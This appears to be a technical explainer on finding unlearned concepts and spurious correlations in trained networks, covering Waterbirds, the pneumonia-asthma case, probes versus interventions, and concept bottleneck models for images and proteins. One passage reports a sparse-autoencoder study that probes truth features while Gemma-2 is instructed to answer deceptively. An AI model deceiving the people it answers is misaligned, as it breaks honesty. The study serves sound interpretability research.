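# Finding Unlearned Concepts and Spurious Correlations in Trained Neural Networks

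## What it means for a network to miss a concept or rely on the wrong one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. The procedure checks only whether the outputs match, not how the network produces them. A bird classifier may identify ducks by their feet and bills or by the water around them. If nearly every duck in the training photographs is swimming, both methods are about equally accurate on those photographs.

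Researchers usually describe how a network reached its answer in terms of concepts. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "webbed feet" or "water background", and that a network may represent in its internal numbers. A network can fail to learn a concept that its builders wanted it to learn, or it can come to rely on one that merely tends to accompany the right answer. A network with either fault can still get an excellent test score.

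### Reading a score as a sum

While a network processes an input, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, or activations. A concept activation is the number that expresses how strongly a concept is present in that one input. An outgoing weight is a number, fixed by training, that sets how much the activation raises or lowers a given output. The simplest way to get from the one to the other is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

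score = (activation 1 × weight 1) + (activation 2 × weight 2) + … + constant

An invented classifier computes a score from two concepts, "webbed feet" with a weight of 1 and "water background" with a weight of 3, plus a constant of −2. It outputs "waterbird" whenever the score is above zero.

| Picture | Webbed feet | Water background | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.6 | waterbird |
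| Duck on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.8 | landbird (wrong) |
| Sparrow by a lake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 2.7 − 2 = 0.8 | waterbird (wrong) |

The network detects the feet equally strongly in both duck pictures, so the mistake on grass comes from the weights. With weights of 4 for feet and 0 for background, the three scores become 1.6, 1.6 and −1.6, all with the correct sign.

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, gave their protein model a linear last layer so that they could inspect the weights connecting each concept to the output. A concept whose weights are all near zero has almost no effect on the output. But the weights describe only the last step, so they cannot show whether the activation labelled "webbed feet" actually responds to webbed feet.

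### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

A readable model once revealed a dangerous pattern in hospital data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that learned if-then rules from the data found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The team showed this rule to its doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

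The correlation between asthma and survival in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used a model that relied on this correlation to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have lost the care that produced it.

Logistic regression learned the same thing. It is a linear readout whose score is converted to a probability by the formula probability = 1 / (1 + e^−score). If having asthma subtracted one point from the score, for example, a patient who would otherwise score −2 would score −3, and the predicted risk would fall from 11.9% to 4.7%. Such a model is easy to repair because someone can find the asthma weight and set it to zero or a positive number.

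Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, though they inferred this rather than measured it. They could have fixed this fault by retraining, but the project rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other similar patterns they had learned.

### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the answer that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to name the type of bird, whatever the background, but in the training set 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

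| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the four sizes but matches them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land. The 95% rule then determines which groups the other three sizes belong to.

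A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these images reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. This worst-group accuracy barely affects the average, because the researchers weight each group by its share of the training data. Suppose the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of that data. Errors on 40% of the group lower the average by about half a point, and a classifier that got the whole group wrong could still average 98.8%.

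A check on the training images would not have caught the problem either, since the network classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%.

Scores on Waterbirds have since risen substantially, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 97% accuracy for the worst group. Such scores may not generalize, however. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one earlier method's worst-group score dropped by about 34.7% when the minority group was made up of different species. Worst-group accuracy measures performance only on the groups that researchers defined and the birds in those groups.

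### Absent, unused, or out of reach

Three different faults could make a classifier call a duck on grass a landbird. From outside they look alike, and they need different repairs.

The information may be absent, so that nothing in the network's activations distinguishes webbed feet from other feet. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the concept from a finished network's activations. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to a real case with composite images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, which the network was meant to identify. When the top digit matched the answer in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the groups where the halves disagreed. Even then, a probe could recover the answer well from the activations if the bottom half was another digit or a piece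 of clothing, but not if the task was to tell cars from trucks. A weak probe result like this is evidence that the information is absent, but not proof, because the information may take a form that the probe cannot read.

Often the information is present in the network, but the output does not use it or other cues outweigh it, as in the invented classifier above. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on their own version of Waterbirds had learned the bird features, even though backgrounds interfered with their predictions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on ordinary test images to 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For a network trained with no counterexamples, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, so they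 may have learned some of the bird features before training on Waterbirds, but the composite images gave similar results without pretraining.

A successful probe therefore does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, and the probe may not even be decoding the intended concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the position of a target object. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe can do well by always outputting the mug's position.

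To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the output responds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tests a network that counts shapes in simple images. In the network's final layers, probes on the patches containing objects predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when those activations were copied from a two-object image into the network as it processed a one-object image, it still answered one.

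The same experiment also produced the reverse result in the middle layers, where copying the activation of one object's patch changed the answer from one to two even though probes recovered the count poorly. The output there depends on the information, but there is no number that someone can identify and change to alter the count alone. Huang and Chang could copy the whole activation, but with four objects even that never restored the full count.

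Changing a labelled activation can also fail to remove the network's reliance on a concept. Suppose the invented classifier has an extra, unlabelled activation that also follows webbed feet, with a weight of 4. Lowering the labelled activation from 0.9 to 0 now reduces the score by 0.9, but the unlabelled one still adds 3.6, so the network still relies heavily on webbed feet.

### Concept bottlenecks and interventions

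One way to make a network's concepts accessible is to build them in before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made a network predict a list of named concepts and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. For knee X-rays, it predicted 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then a grade of arthritis. For birds, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then one of 200 species. Accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on X-rays. Its concept predictions for birds were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with about 9% for probes on the ordinary network.

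In this design, a person can intervene by setting a concept activation by hand, and the rest of the network then computes a new answer from it. Doing this to push a model's outputs toward or away from a concept, without retraining, is called steering. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted signs per X-ray with the radiologists' values, the typical error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a model whose training had put too much emphasis on the grade and too little on the signs, correct values made the answers slightly worse. Interventions also helped less when the last stage was a linear readout, which is easy to inspect, than when it was a small multilayer network. The researchers could not explain why.

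Concept leakage is a common problem in which an activation carries information beyond the concept it is labeled with. The model's last stage then uses this extra information, which, according to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of interventions. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe a test in which models still gave values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it.

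Generative models have a further difficulty, because no list of concepts covers everything in an output such as a picture of a face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore added an unknown part beside the named concepts and a training penalty that discourages overlap between the two. The penalty does not guarantee separation, and any concept information that stays in the unknown part acts like the unlabelled activation in the example above.

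### Sparse autoencoders

Most networks have no bottleneck, and their individual activations often respond to several unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. People label the features only afterwards, by working out what each one seems to respond to. To see what depended on a feature, researchers ablate (remove) it by subtracting its term from the activations, then run the rest of the model.

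In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a probe to read truth and falsehood from that layer while instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Of the 200 features that counted most for the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller on statements not used to select the features, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. The dictionary is also an approximation, and the part of the layer it fails to reconstruct may contain a concept.

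### Three senses of a "known" limitation

Researchers say that a model has a known limitation in three senses, and each gives a detection method a different kind of test.

In the first, the experimenter planted the defect. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately spoiled the training signal for aromaticity, a property of proteins, and then checked whether they could detect the fault from the model's weights. Because they knew the right answer, they could score the method. But a deliberate fault may be cruder and easier to find than one that arises on its own.

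A limitation also counts as known if people expected it because the concept is hard to learn. The same researchers rely on "prior knowledge of how challenging a concept is to learn" when they look for bugs. A tiny weight suggests that something went wrong in training if the concept is easy, but if the concept is hard, it may only confirm what a biologist would have guessed, and that guess could be wrong.

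Lastly, people may discover a limitation in a finished model and take it into account when they use it, as the pneumonia project did. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out that correcting a concept by hand fixes one case but the same flaw returns with the next input, so they remove the unwanted concepts and retrain. Finding one flaw also doesn't show whether others remain. Two decades after the asthma rule was found, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new readable model to one of the project's datasets. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, probably for the same reason, and the original project had noticed neither effect.

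## Image generators trained with scrambled concept labels

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* describes an early test with a planted defect. Ismail and colleagues built a concept bottleneck layer into three kinds of image generator, trained some of them on randomised concept labels, and checked whether the fault showed up in the layer's numbers. The first kind, a generative adversarial network (GAN), learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The second, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress images into a short list of numbers and rebuild them from it. The third, a diffusion model, starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Most of the tests used Celeb-A, which contains celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling", or Color-MNIST, which contains coloured handwritten digits.

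### Named concepts and a remainder

One number per concept is too little to draw a picture from, since a smile has to suit the face it appears on. The bottleneck therefore computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each concept: w⁺ for the concept being present and w⁻ for its being absent. A small network reads both and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. This probability is the concept activation, and it sets how the layer mixes the two vectors:

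w = p × w⁺ + (1 − p) × w⁻

Suppose that for "smiling" w⁺ is (2, 0), w⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.2. The layer then passes on (0.4, 0.8). To produce a smile, a user sets p to 1, and the layer passes on (2, 0) instead. Another vector, for the unknown part, carries everything else, such as pose or background. The rest of the generator turns all these vectors into an image.

Training minimises a sum of three losses, where α and β set how much the last two count:

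total loss = task loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

The task loss is the usual objective for that kind of generator, and it is the only term that trains the generator to make images look real. The concept loss compares p with the label, and without it p could represent anything. It is −log p if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent, so a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 when the concept is present and 2.3 when it is absent.

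The orthogonality loss discourages the unknown part from duplicating a named concept, because duplication would weaken interventions. It penalises the absolute cosine similarity between the unknown vector and each concept vector, which is 1 if the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. But vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. For example, (s, 0) and (0, s) are at right angles for every value of s, and s can be read from either one.

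### What the scrambled labels did

For the first test, Ismail and colleagues trained one model on the true concept labels and another on randomised ones. They used GANs for the digits and diffusion models for the faces, and tracked how accurately each model predicted the concepts on held-out images. The models trained on randomised labels never did better than chance.

That result was almost inevitable, because random labels have no connection to the images. It does show that the accuracy curve can reveal when a model hasn't learned a concept. The curve doesn't identify the cause, since a concept with too few examples could produce the same flat line.

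In the second test, the researchers trained two GANs on Color-MNIST and corrupted only the "red" labels for one of them. The training loss for "green" fell in both models, but the loss for "red" fell only in the model trained on intact labels. Plotting the loss separately for each concept therefore showed that the problem was with "red".

They could also find the defect after training by generating random images and plotting a histogram of the probabilities that the layer assigned to "red". A model that can recognise red should give values near 1 for red digits and near 0 for the rest, while a model trained on coin-flip labels gets its lowest loss by outputting 0.5 every time. In the experiment, only the working model's histogram captured the distribution of red. This check needs no labelled images, but it requires knowing roughly how common the concept should be.

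"Red" is unlearned here because the concept layer doesn't detect it. The generator may still have drawn red digits well, since the task loss rewarded realistic colours and the unknown part could encode them, but the builders had no working control for red.

Both tests used labels that carried no information, and partly scrambled labels would be harder to detect. If a tenth of a concept's labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector scores 90% on held-out labels with the same noise, and its curve looks like that of a detector that gets one case in ten wrong on clean labels.

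Consistently wrong labels would not lower the curve, because a network can learn a swapped label as easily as a correct one. Ismail and colleagues planted two such faults in a diffusion model's training data. They swapped the labels for the painters Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, and they added about a thousand pictures of cups of water labeled "empty". The faults appeared only when the researchers set the concepts by hand. Turning on "Thomas Kinkade" produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh, and turning on "empty" produced cups that were not empty. Setting the concepts directly let the researchers rule out a misread request and look for the error in the labels, but a person still had to look at the pictures to notice the faults.

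### How often steering worked

To measure steering, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real images. They generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect the concept, then turned the concept on and regenerated them. The score is the share of regenerated images in which the classifier detected the concept. For comparison, they used conventional generators that take the desired labels as an extra input or are guided by them. ACGAN, for example, is a GAN with a built-in classifier that checks its images against the labels. "CB" marks the versions with a concept bottleneck.

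| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Celeb-A, 8 concepts | Celeb-A, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| ACGAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| CB-GAN | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, better of two conventional methods | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| CB-Diffusion | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Conditional VAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| CB-VAE | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

Models with the bottleneck scored higher in every comparison, and their lead over the conventional GANs grew sharply when the number of concepts rose from 8 to 40. The scores were still low, and even CB-GAN failed to produce the requested concept about three times out of four.

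CB-GAN's success rate also varied widely between concepts. It was 53.7% for "male" but only 8.2% for "mouth open", where ACGAN reached 13.5%. ACGAN also did slightly better on "high cheekbones". Excluding "male", CB-GAN averaged 18.6% over the other four concepts reported individually, compared with 12.0% for ACGAN. When the researchers set several concepts at once, CB-GAN did better with up to three, but with five it scored 36.0% and ACGAN scored 55.0%.

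CB-GAN's steering success fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, 16.5% without the unknown part and 11.0% without the concept loss. Removing the unknown part also made the images much less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose to 44.1. An ordinary generator's distance was 8 or 9, and adding the complete bottleneck changed it by at most 0.2.

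Without the concept loss, nothing ties the control called "smiling" to smiles, yet turning on such controls made the named concept appear in 11.0% of images. Some of these appearances are probably accidental, since any change to a face can push it across a classifier's threshold. ACGAN's rate is lower, at 9.2%, so it may reflect little real control.

### Detecting a concept without using it

High concept accuracy, like a successful probe, does not show that the generator uses the concept. If w⁺ and w⁻ are identical for some concept, the mixing formula gives the same w for every p, so the control has no effect. The small network can still predict the concept perfectly from the vectors, so the accuracy curve and the histogram both look good.

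Concept leakage can also affect the vectors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats this leakage as a general weakness of such designs. An intervention on "smiling" replaces p but leaves both vectors unchanged, including any other information they carry.

Ismail and colleagues treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important ones for an image. But a probability measures how strongly the layer registers a concept, not how much the image depends on it. In the protein model they later developed from this work, one can read that dependence from a single outgoing weight, but this isn't possible in the image generator because many nonlinear layers lie between the bottleneck and the pixels.

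To support their interpretation, the researchers set "male" and "smiling" by hand in 50 faces from the VAE, inspected the results, and found that 87% matched. Their classifier test had given the VAE 14.3% for "male" and 19.4% for "smiling". They don't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that the classifier test included only faces that lacked the concept, whereas a randomly chosen face may already match the value being set.

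### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

The 2024 method requires training a generator from scratch, with concept labels for at least some of the images. On Celeb-A, labelling about 20% of the images was enough to match full labelling. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead adds concepts to a trained generator that stays frozen, so the same checks can apply to generators not designed for inspection.

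They did this in two ways. One inserts a small autoencoder into the middle of the generator. The autoencoder converts the activations there into named concepts plus an unknown part, then back into activations. The other, the concept controller, only predicts concepts from the activations. To steer with it, an optimiser searches for a small change to the activations that makes the controller predict the wanted concept, and the frozen generator produces an image from the changed activations. Researchers use similar searches to fool classifiers, and here too the prediction may change while the image barely changes. Kulkarni and colleagues nonetheless report large improvements in steering over the 2024 method.

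The steering score from the 2024 paper measures only the requested concept, so an intervention that adds a smile counts as a full success even if it also changes the person's hair and apparent age. In *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) measured such side effects in a generator of small molecules. Their concepts were chemical substructures such as a four-membered ring, which software can identify exactly, so the score did not depend on a trained classifier.

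With ten concepts, the bottleneck produced the requested substructure in 32.0% of attempts, about twice the 16.1% of a conventional generator that takes the labels as input. But only 54.8% of the other concepts kept their values, compared with 78.2% for the conventional generator. With 35 concepts chosen to be uncorrelated, the bottleneck produced the requested substructure in 13.5% of attempts and the conventional generator in 15.1%.

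Some requests may have failed because they described molecules unlike any in the training data. Balaji and colleagues therefore also steered toward the nearest combination of concepts that did occur in that data. The bottleneck's success rate on the 35 concepts then rose to 25.1%, compared with 18.9% for the conventional generator, but the bottleneck still disturbed more of the other concepts. They suspect concept leakage and partly blame the simple network they used to compute the concepts.

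Researchers disagree about where to stop information from leaking past the named concepts. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, attribute the leak to the unknown part and remove it, so that all information must pass through the named concepts. On generated faces, their concept accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 74.4% for the autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues, and image quality was practically the same. The gain is small, and their evidence for cleaner interventions consists of example pictures. Still, they avoided the collapse in quality that Ismail and colleagues saw without an unknown part, probably because they kept a frozen generator that could already produce faces.

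In *A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models*, Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues (2026) change the concept values instead. A probability such as 0.83 can encode extra information in its exact value, so they restrict each concept to present or absent. They test turning concepts both on and off, and report that the restriction consistently improves steering.

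## A protein language model that did not learn aromaticity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in an alphabet of 20 letters. Protein language models learn from large collections of these strings, often by filling in masked (hidden) letters. A designer can then mask a few letters of an existing protein and use the model to generate replacements.

Ismail and colleagues built a concept bottleneck into a protein language model so that designers could control which properties of a protein change. They presented the model, CB-pLM, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has 718 named concepts, including electric charge and aromaticity. Aromaticity is the share of a protein's amino acids that are phenylalanine (F), tyrosine (Y) or tryptophan (W), the three that contain a benzene ring.

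Unlike the image generators, CB-pLM has only one linear layer between its concepts and its output, so its weights show what a control can do before anyone uses it. The researchers tested this with the corrupted aromaticity signal.

### From a concept to an amino acid

To fill in a masked letter, CB-pLM reads the rest of the sequence and computes a value c for each concept. It multiplies each value by that concept's embedding e, a list of numbers that the model learned in training and that stays the same for every protein. As in the image generators, an unknown part carries the rest, such as clues from neighbouring letters about what fits at this position. A linear decoder then gives each of the 20 amino acids a score:

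score of amino acid v = c₁ × (w_v1 · e₁) + c₂ × (w_v2 · e₂) + … + contribution of the unknown part + constant

Here w_vi is the list of decoder weights connecting concept i to amino acid v. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training uses the same three losses as for the image generators.

If someone raises concept i by an amount Δ and leaves everything else alone, only one term in the sum changes. The score of amino acid v therefore changes by

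Δ × (w_vi · e_i)

The product in brackets is the concept's outgoing weight for that amino acid. For example, if the embedding for charge is (2, 1) and the decoder weights for lysine are (0.2, 0.1), the outgoing weight is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Raising charge by 2 then adds 1 to lysine's score.

The model converts scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x:

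probability of v = exp(score of v) / sum of exp(score) over all 20 amino acids

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which doesn't change the probabilities. Only differences between outgoing weights affect the probabilities. An invented example shows the effect of raising a concept by 2 at a position where all 20 amino acids start at 5%.

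| Outgoing weights | Lysine afterwards | Glutamate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for lysine, −0.5 for glutamate, 0 for the rest | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 for lysine, −0.001 for glutamate, 0 for the rest | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 for all 20 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A control can therefore fail because its weights are near zero or because they are all equal, and looking only for small weights would miss the second case.

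Even a good control has little effect where the unknown part strongly favours one amino acid. If glycine is 99 times as likely as lysine at some position, the intervention in the first row reduces that ratio to about 36, and the model will still nearly always choose glycine.

### Weights that match the chemistry

In a working model, the weights for charge matched the amino acids' charges at neutral pH. They were negative for aspartate (D) and glutamate (E) and positive for arginine (R) and lysine (K). The weights for aromaticity were high for F, Y and W.

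Histidine provides a finer test because its charge depends on acidity. CB-pLM has separate concepts for charge at pH 6 (slightly acidic) and pH 7 (neutral). The share of histidines with a positive charge is roughly 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − 6)), or 50% at pH 6 and 9% at pH 7, so histidine should matter more to charge at pH 6. Ismail and colleagues found that its weight did differ between the two concepts. The model had no table of charged amino acids, so it must have learned this from the data.

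People can also use weights like these to find consistently wrong labels, which they could not do with the accuracy curves of the image generators. If someone swapped the labels for high and low charge, a model could learn the swapped labels well, but D and E would have positive weights. A chemist could spot the mistake without generating any proteins. However, this only works if someone knows what weights to expect, and hardly anyone could predict the signs of all 20 for a concept such as a protein's role in the cell.

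### The planted fault

The researchers spoiled the aromaticity values by normalising them badly. Normalisation rescales the values of different concepts to comparable ranges, so that each concept has a reasonable influence on training. Bad normalisation can squeeze the values for all proteins into a narrow band, such as 0.49 to 0.51. A model that always outputs 0.5 is then never off by more than 0.01, so learning to distinguish one protein from another would barely reduce its error.

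In the model that did not learn aromaticity, the weights connecting aromaticity to the amino acids were essentially zero, even for the aromatic ones, F, Y and W. Ismail and colleagues correctly predicted that interventions on aromaticity would fail.

The failed interventions add less evidence than they seem to. With weights near zero, the formula guarantees that changing the concept barely changes the output, so the experiment mainly confirmed that the software worked as designed. The informative result is that a fault in the training data produced near-zero weights.

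That was not guaranteed, because a concept that carries no information could still have large weights. If a spoiled concept has the value 0.5 for every protein, an outgoing weight of 2 for leucine adds 1 to leucine's score every time, just as the constant in the formula could. The model can predict amino acids equally well with or without that weight. With it, turning up the concept would add leucine to the protein, whatever the concept's name.

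Aromaticity was also a favourable test case because it depends only on how often three letters occur. It should be one of the easiest concepts to learn, so a near-zero weight is immediately suspicious.

"Unlearned" here means that the output does not use the named concept, so the designer cannot use that concept to control aromaticity. The near-zero weights do not show whether the bottleneck can still tell aromatic proteins from others. Nor do they show that the model has trouble placing F, Y and W, since it can choose those letters using the unknown part. If it could not, it would predict masked letters badly.

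The researchers had introduced the fault deliberately, so they knew they could repair it by normalising aromaticity correctly and retraining the model. A user who had only the faulty model could compensate by adding a fixed amount to the scores of F, Y and W. This works because aromaticity is a simple count, and most concepts have no similar shortcut.

Reading the weights still takes much less work than trying every control. Testing all 718 concepts on 10,000 sequences in each direction would require generating more than 14 million proteins, whereas the outgoing weights fit in a table with 718 rows and 20 columns.

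### How far the working controls moved a protein

In their main test of control, Ismail and colleagues intervened on 14 concepts, using 10,000 sequences to test increases and 10,000 to test decreases. They masked 5% of each sequence, set the concept and let the model fill in the masked parts. CB-pLM shifted the concepts about three times as far as the baseline models. When the researchers set two concepts at once, CB-pLM succeeded 94% of the time.

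The masking lets CB-pLM change only 15 amino acids in a protein of 300, so it can raise aromaticity by at most five percentage points. Its threefold advantage over the baselines does not show how close it came to that limit.

The models ranged from 24 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones were no easier to control. The formula suggests this is because extra layers help a model read the sequence, but the step from concept to amino acid is linear at every size.

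Leaving 95% of the sequence alone also protects the protein, which steering can otherwise damage. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered ESM-2, a widely used protein language model without a bottleneck, by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it rewrote whole sequences. As they increased the strength, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but a structure-prediction program's confidence in the proteins fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In one case the model produced a sequence of only glycine, which had a predicted solubility of 0.99.

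The solubility score was part of the problem because it came from another trained network, which can be wrong about strange sequences. Charge and aromaticity are calculated from the sequence with a formula, so they are harder to get wrong. But a protein with exactly the requested charge can still be useless.

A large outgoing weight suggests that the model can control a concept, but this is weaker evidence than a small weight gives that it can't. A large weight makes certain amino acids more likely, which is enough for charge or aromaticity because they depend mainly on how many of each amino acid there are. Many other properties depend on where the amino acids are. The weight is the same at every position, so raising a concept pushes every masked letter toward the same amino acids and cannot by itself place two cysteines the right distance apart.

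Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, ran into a similar difficulty with sparse autoencoder features in ESM-2. For each of four structures, they chose the feature that detected it best and forced that feature to a high value while the model wrote new sequences. The strongest detector was for zinc fingers, small structures that typically hold a zinc ion. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.907 out of 1, but forcing it high never produced a zinc finger. Only the helix improved consistently. The researchers note that a helix depends on amino acids close together in the chain, whereas the other structures depend on matches between distant ones.

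They had picked their features by how well each one detected a structure, but as with probes, detecting a structure does not guarantee control over it. For ordinary language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to a topic in the input from features that promote it in the output, and finds that the second kind steers much better. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the dictionary's weights alone to predict how strongly researchers will have to push a feature. Features whose directions lie close to many others need less of a push, because steering activates the neighbours as well. Both results support checking how a concept is connected to the output before trying to steer with it, although activating a feature's neighbours may also cause unintended changes.

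### When a small weight is not a fault

Ismail and colleagues deliberately introduced one defect and found it, but a single case cannot give an error rate. They also set no threshold for what counts as a "near zero" weight, so anyone applying the method to all 718 concepts has to decide which small weights indicate a problem.

Scale complicates that decision. Doubling a concept's embedding and halving its decoder weights leaves the model unchanged, so neither is informative alone, and only their product counts. The product in turn has to be compared with how much the concept normally varies:

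reach of a concept = its typical variation × (largest outgoing weight − smallest outgoing weight)

In one image classifier examined in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), each concept activation typically varies by only about 0.00001. The classifier rescales the activations to a standard spread before its last layer uses them. Without this rescaling, the last layer would need weights about 100,000 times larger to have the same effect.

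The same issue affects the aromaticity experiment, since bad normalisation is a fault of scale. If it had made all the values a thousand times too large, weights a thousand times smaller than usual would have been correct. The failed interventions count against this harmless explanation, as long as the researchers varied aromaticity across the range of values it had in the faulty model.

A small weight may be right for a concept that barely helps predict the next amino acid, or it may mean that the model had too few examples of the concept. *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes* (2016) reports both patterns in a system that recognises actions in photographs from a weighted sum of detected concepts. The most common concepts had low weights, since something that appears in almost every picture does not help tell actions apart. Rare concepts also had low weights, probably because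 their detectors had learned from few examples and were unreliable. Only the rare concepts would benefit from more data, but the weights alone do not distinguish the two groups.

Even a fairly accurate threshold would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the 718 concepts are broken, and that a threshold catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag about 45 concepts, and fewer than a quarter of them would be broken. A biologist could check 45 concepts by hand. But the same design has since been used for text in Steerling-8B, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that this model has more than a hundred thousand concepts. At that scale, the same 5% rate would give thousands of false alarms.

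### How information leaks between concepts

Outgoing weights are only as meaningful as the concept values they multiply, and concept leakage can distort those values. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage between concepts with an inequality. Let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other. Concept i leaks information about concept j if

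I(model's value for i; true value of j) > I(true value of i; true value of j)

For example, charge leaks if the model's number for charge reveals more about a protein's aromaticity than its actual charge does.

Leakage can occur even if nothing in training encourages it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) describes a network trained to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always "no", so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the first network's two outputs with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

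The extra information was in the exact output values. A network that estimates the probability that an image is a 4 gives slightly different numbers for a 1 and an 8, depending on how far each image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Those differences follow the general shape of the digit. The output for "4" was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

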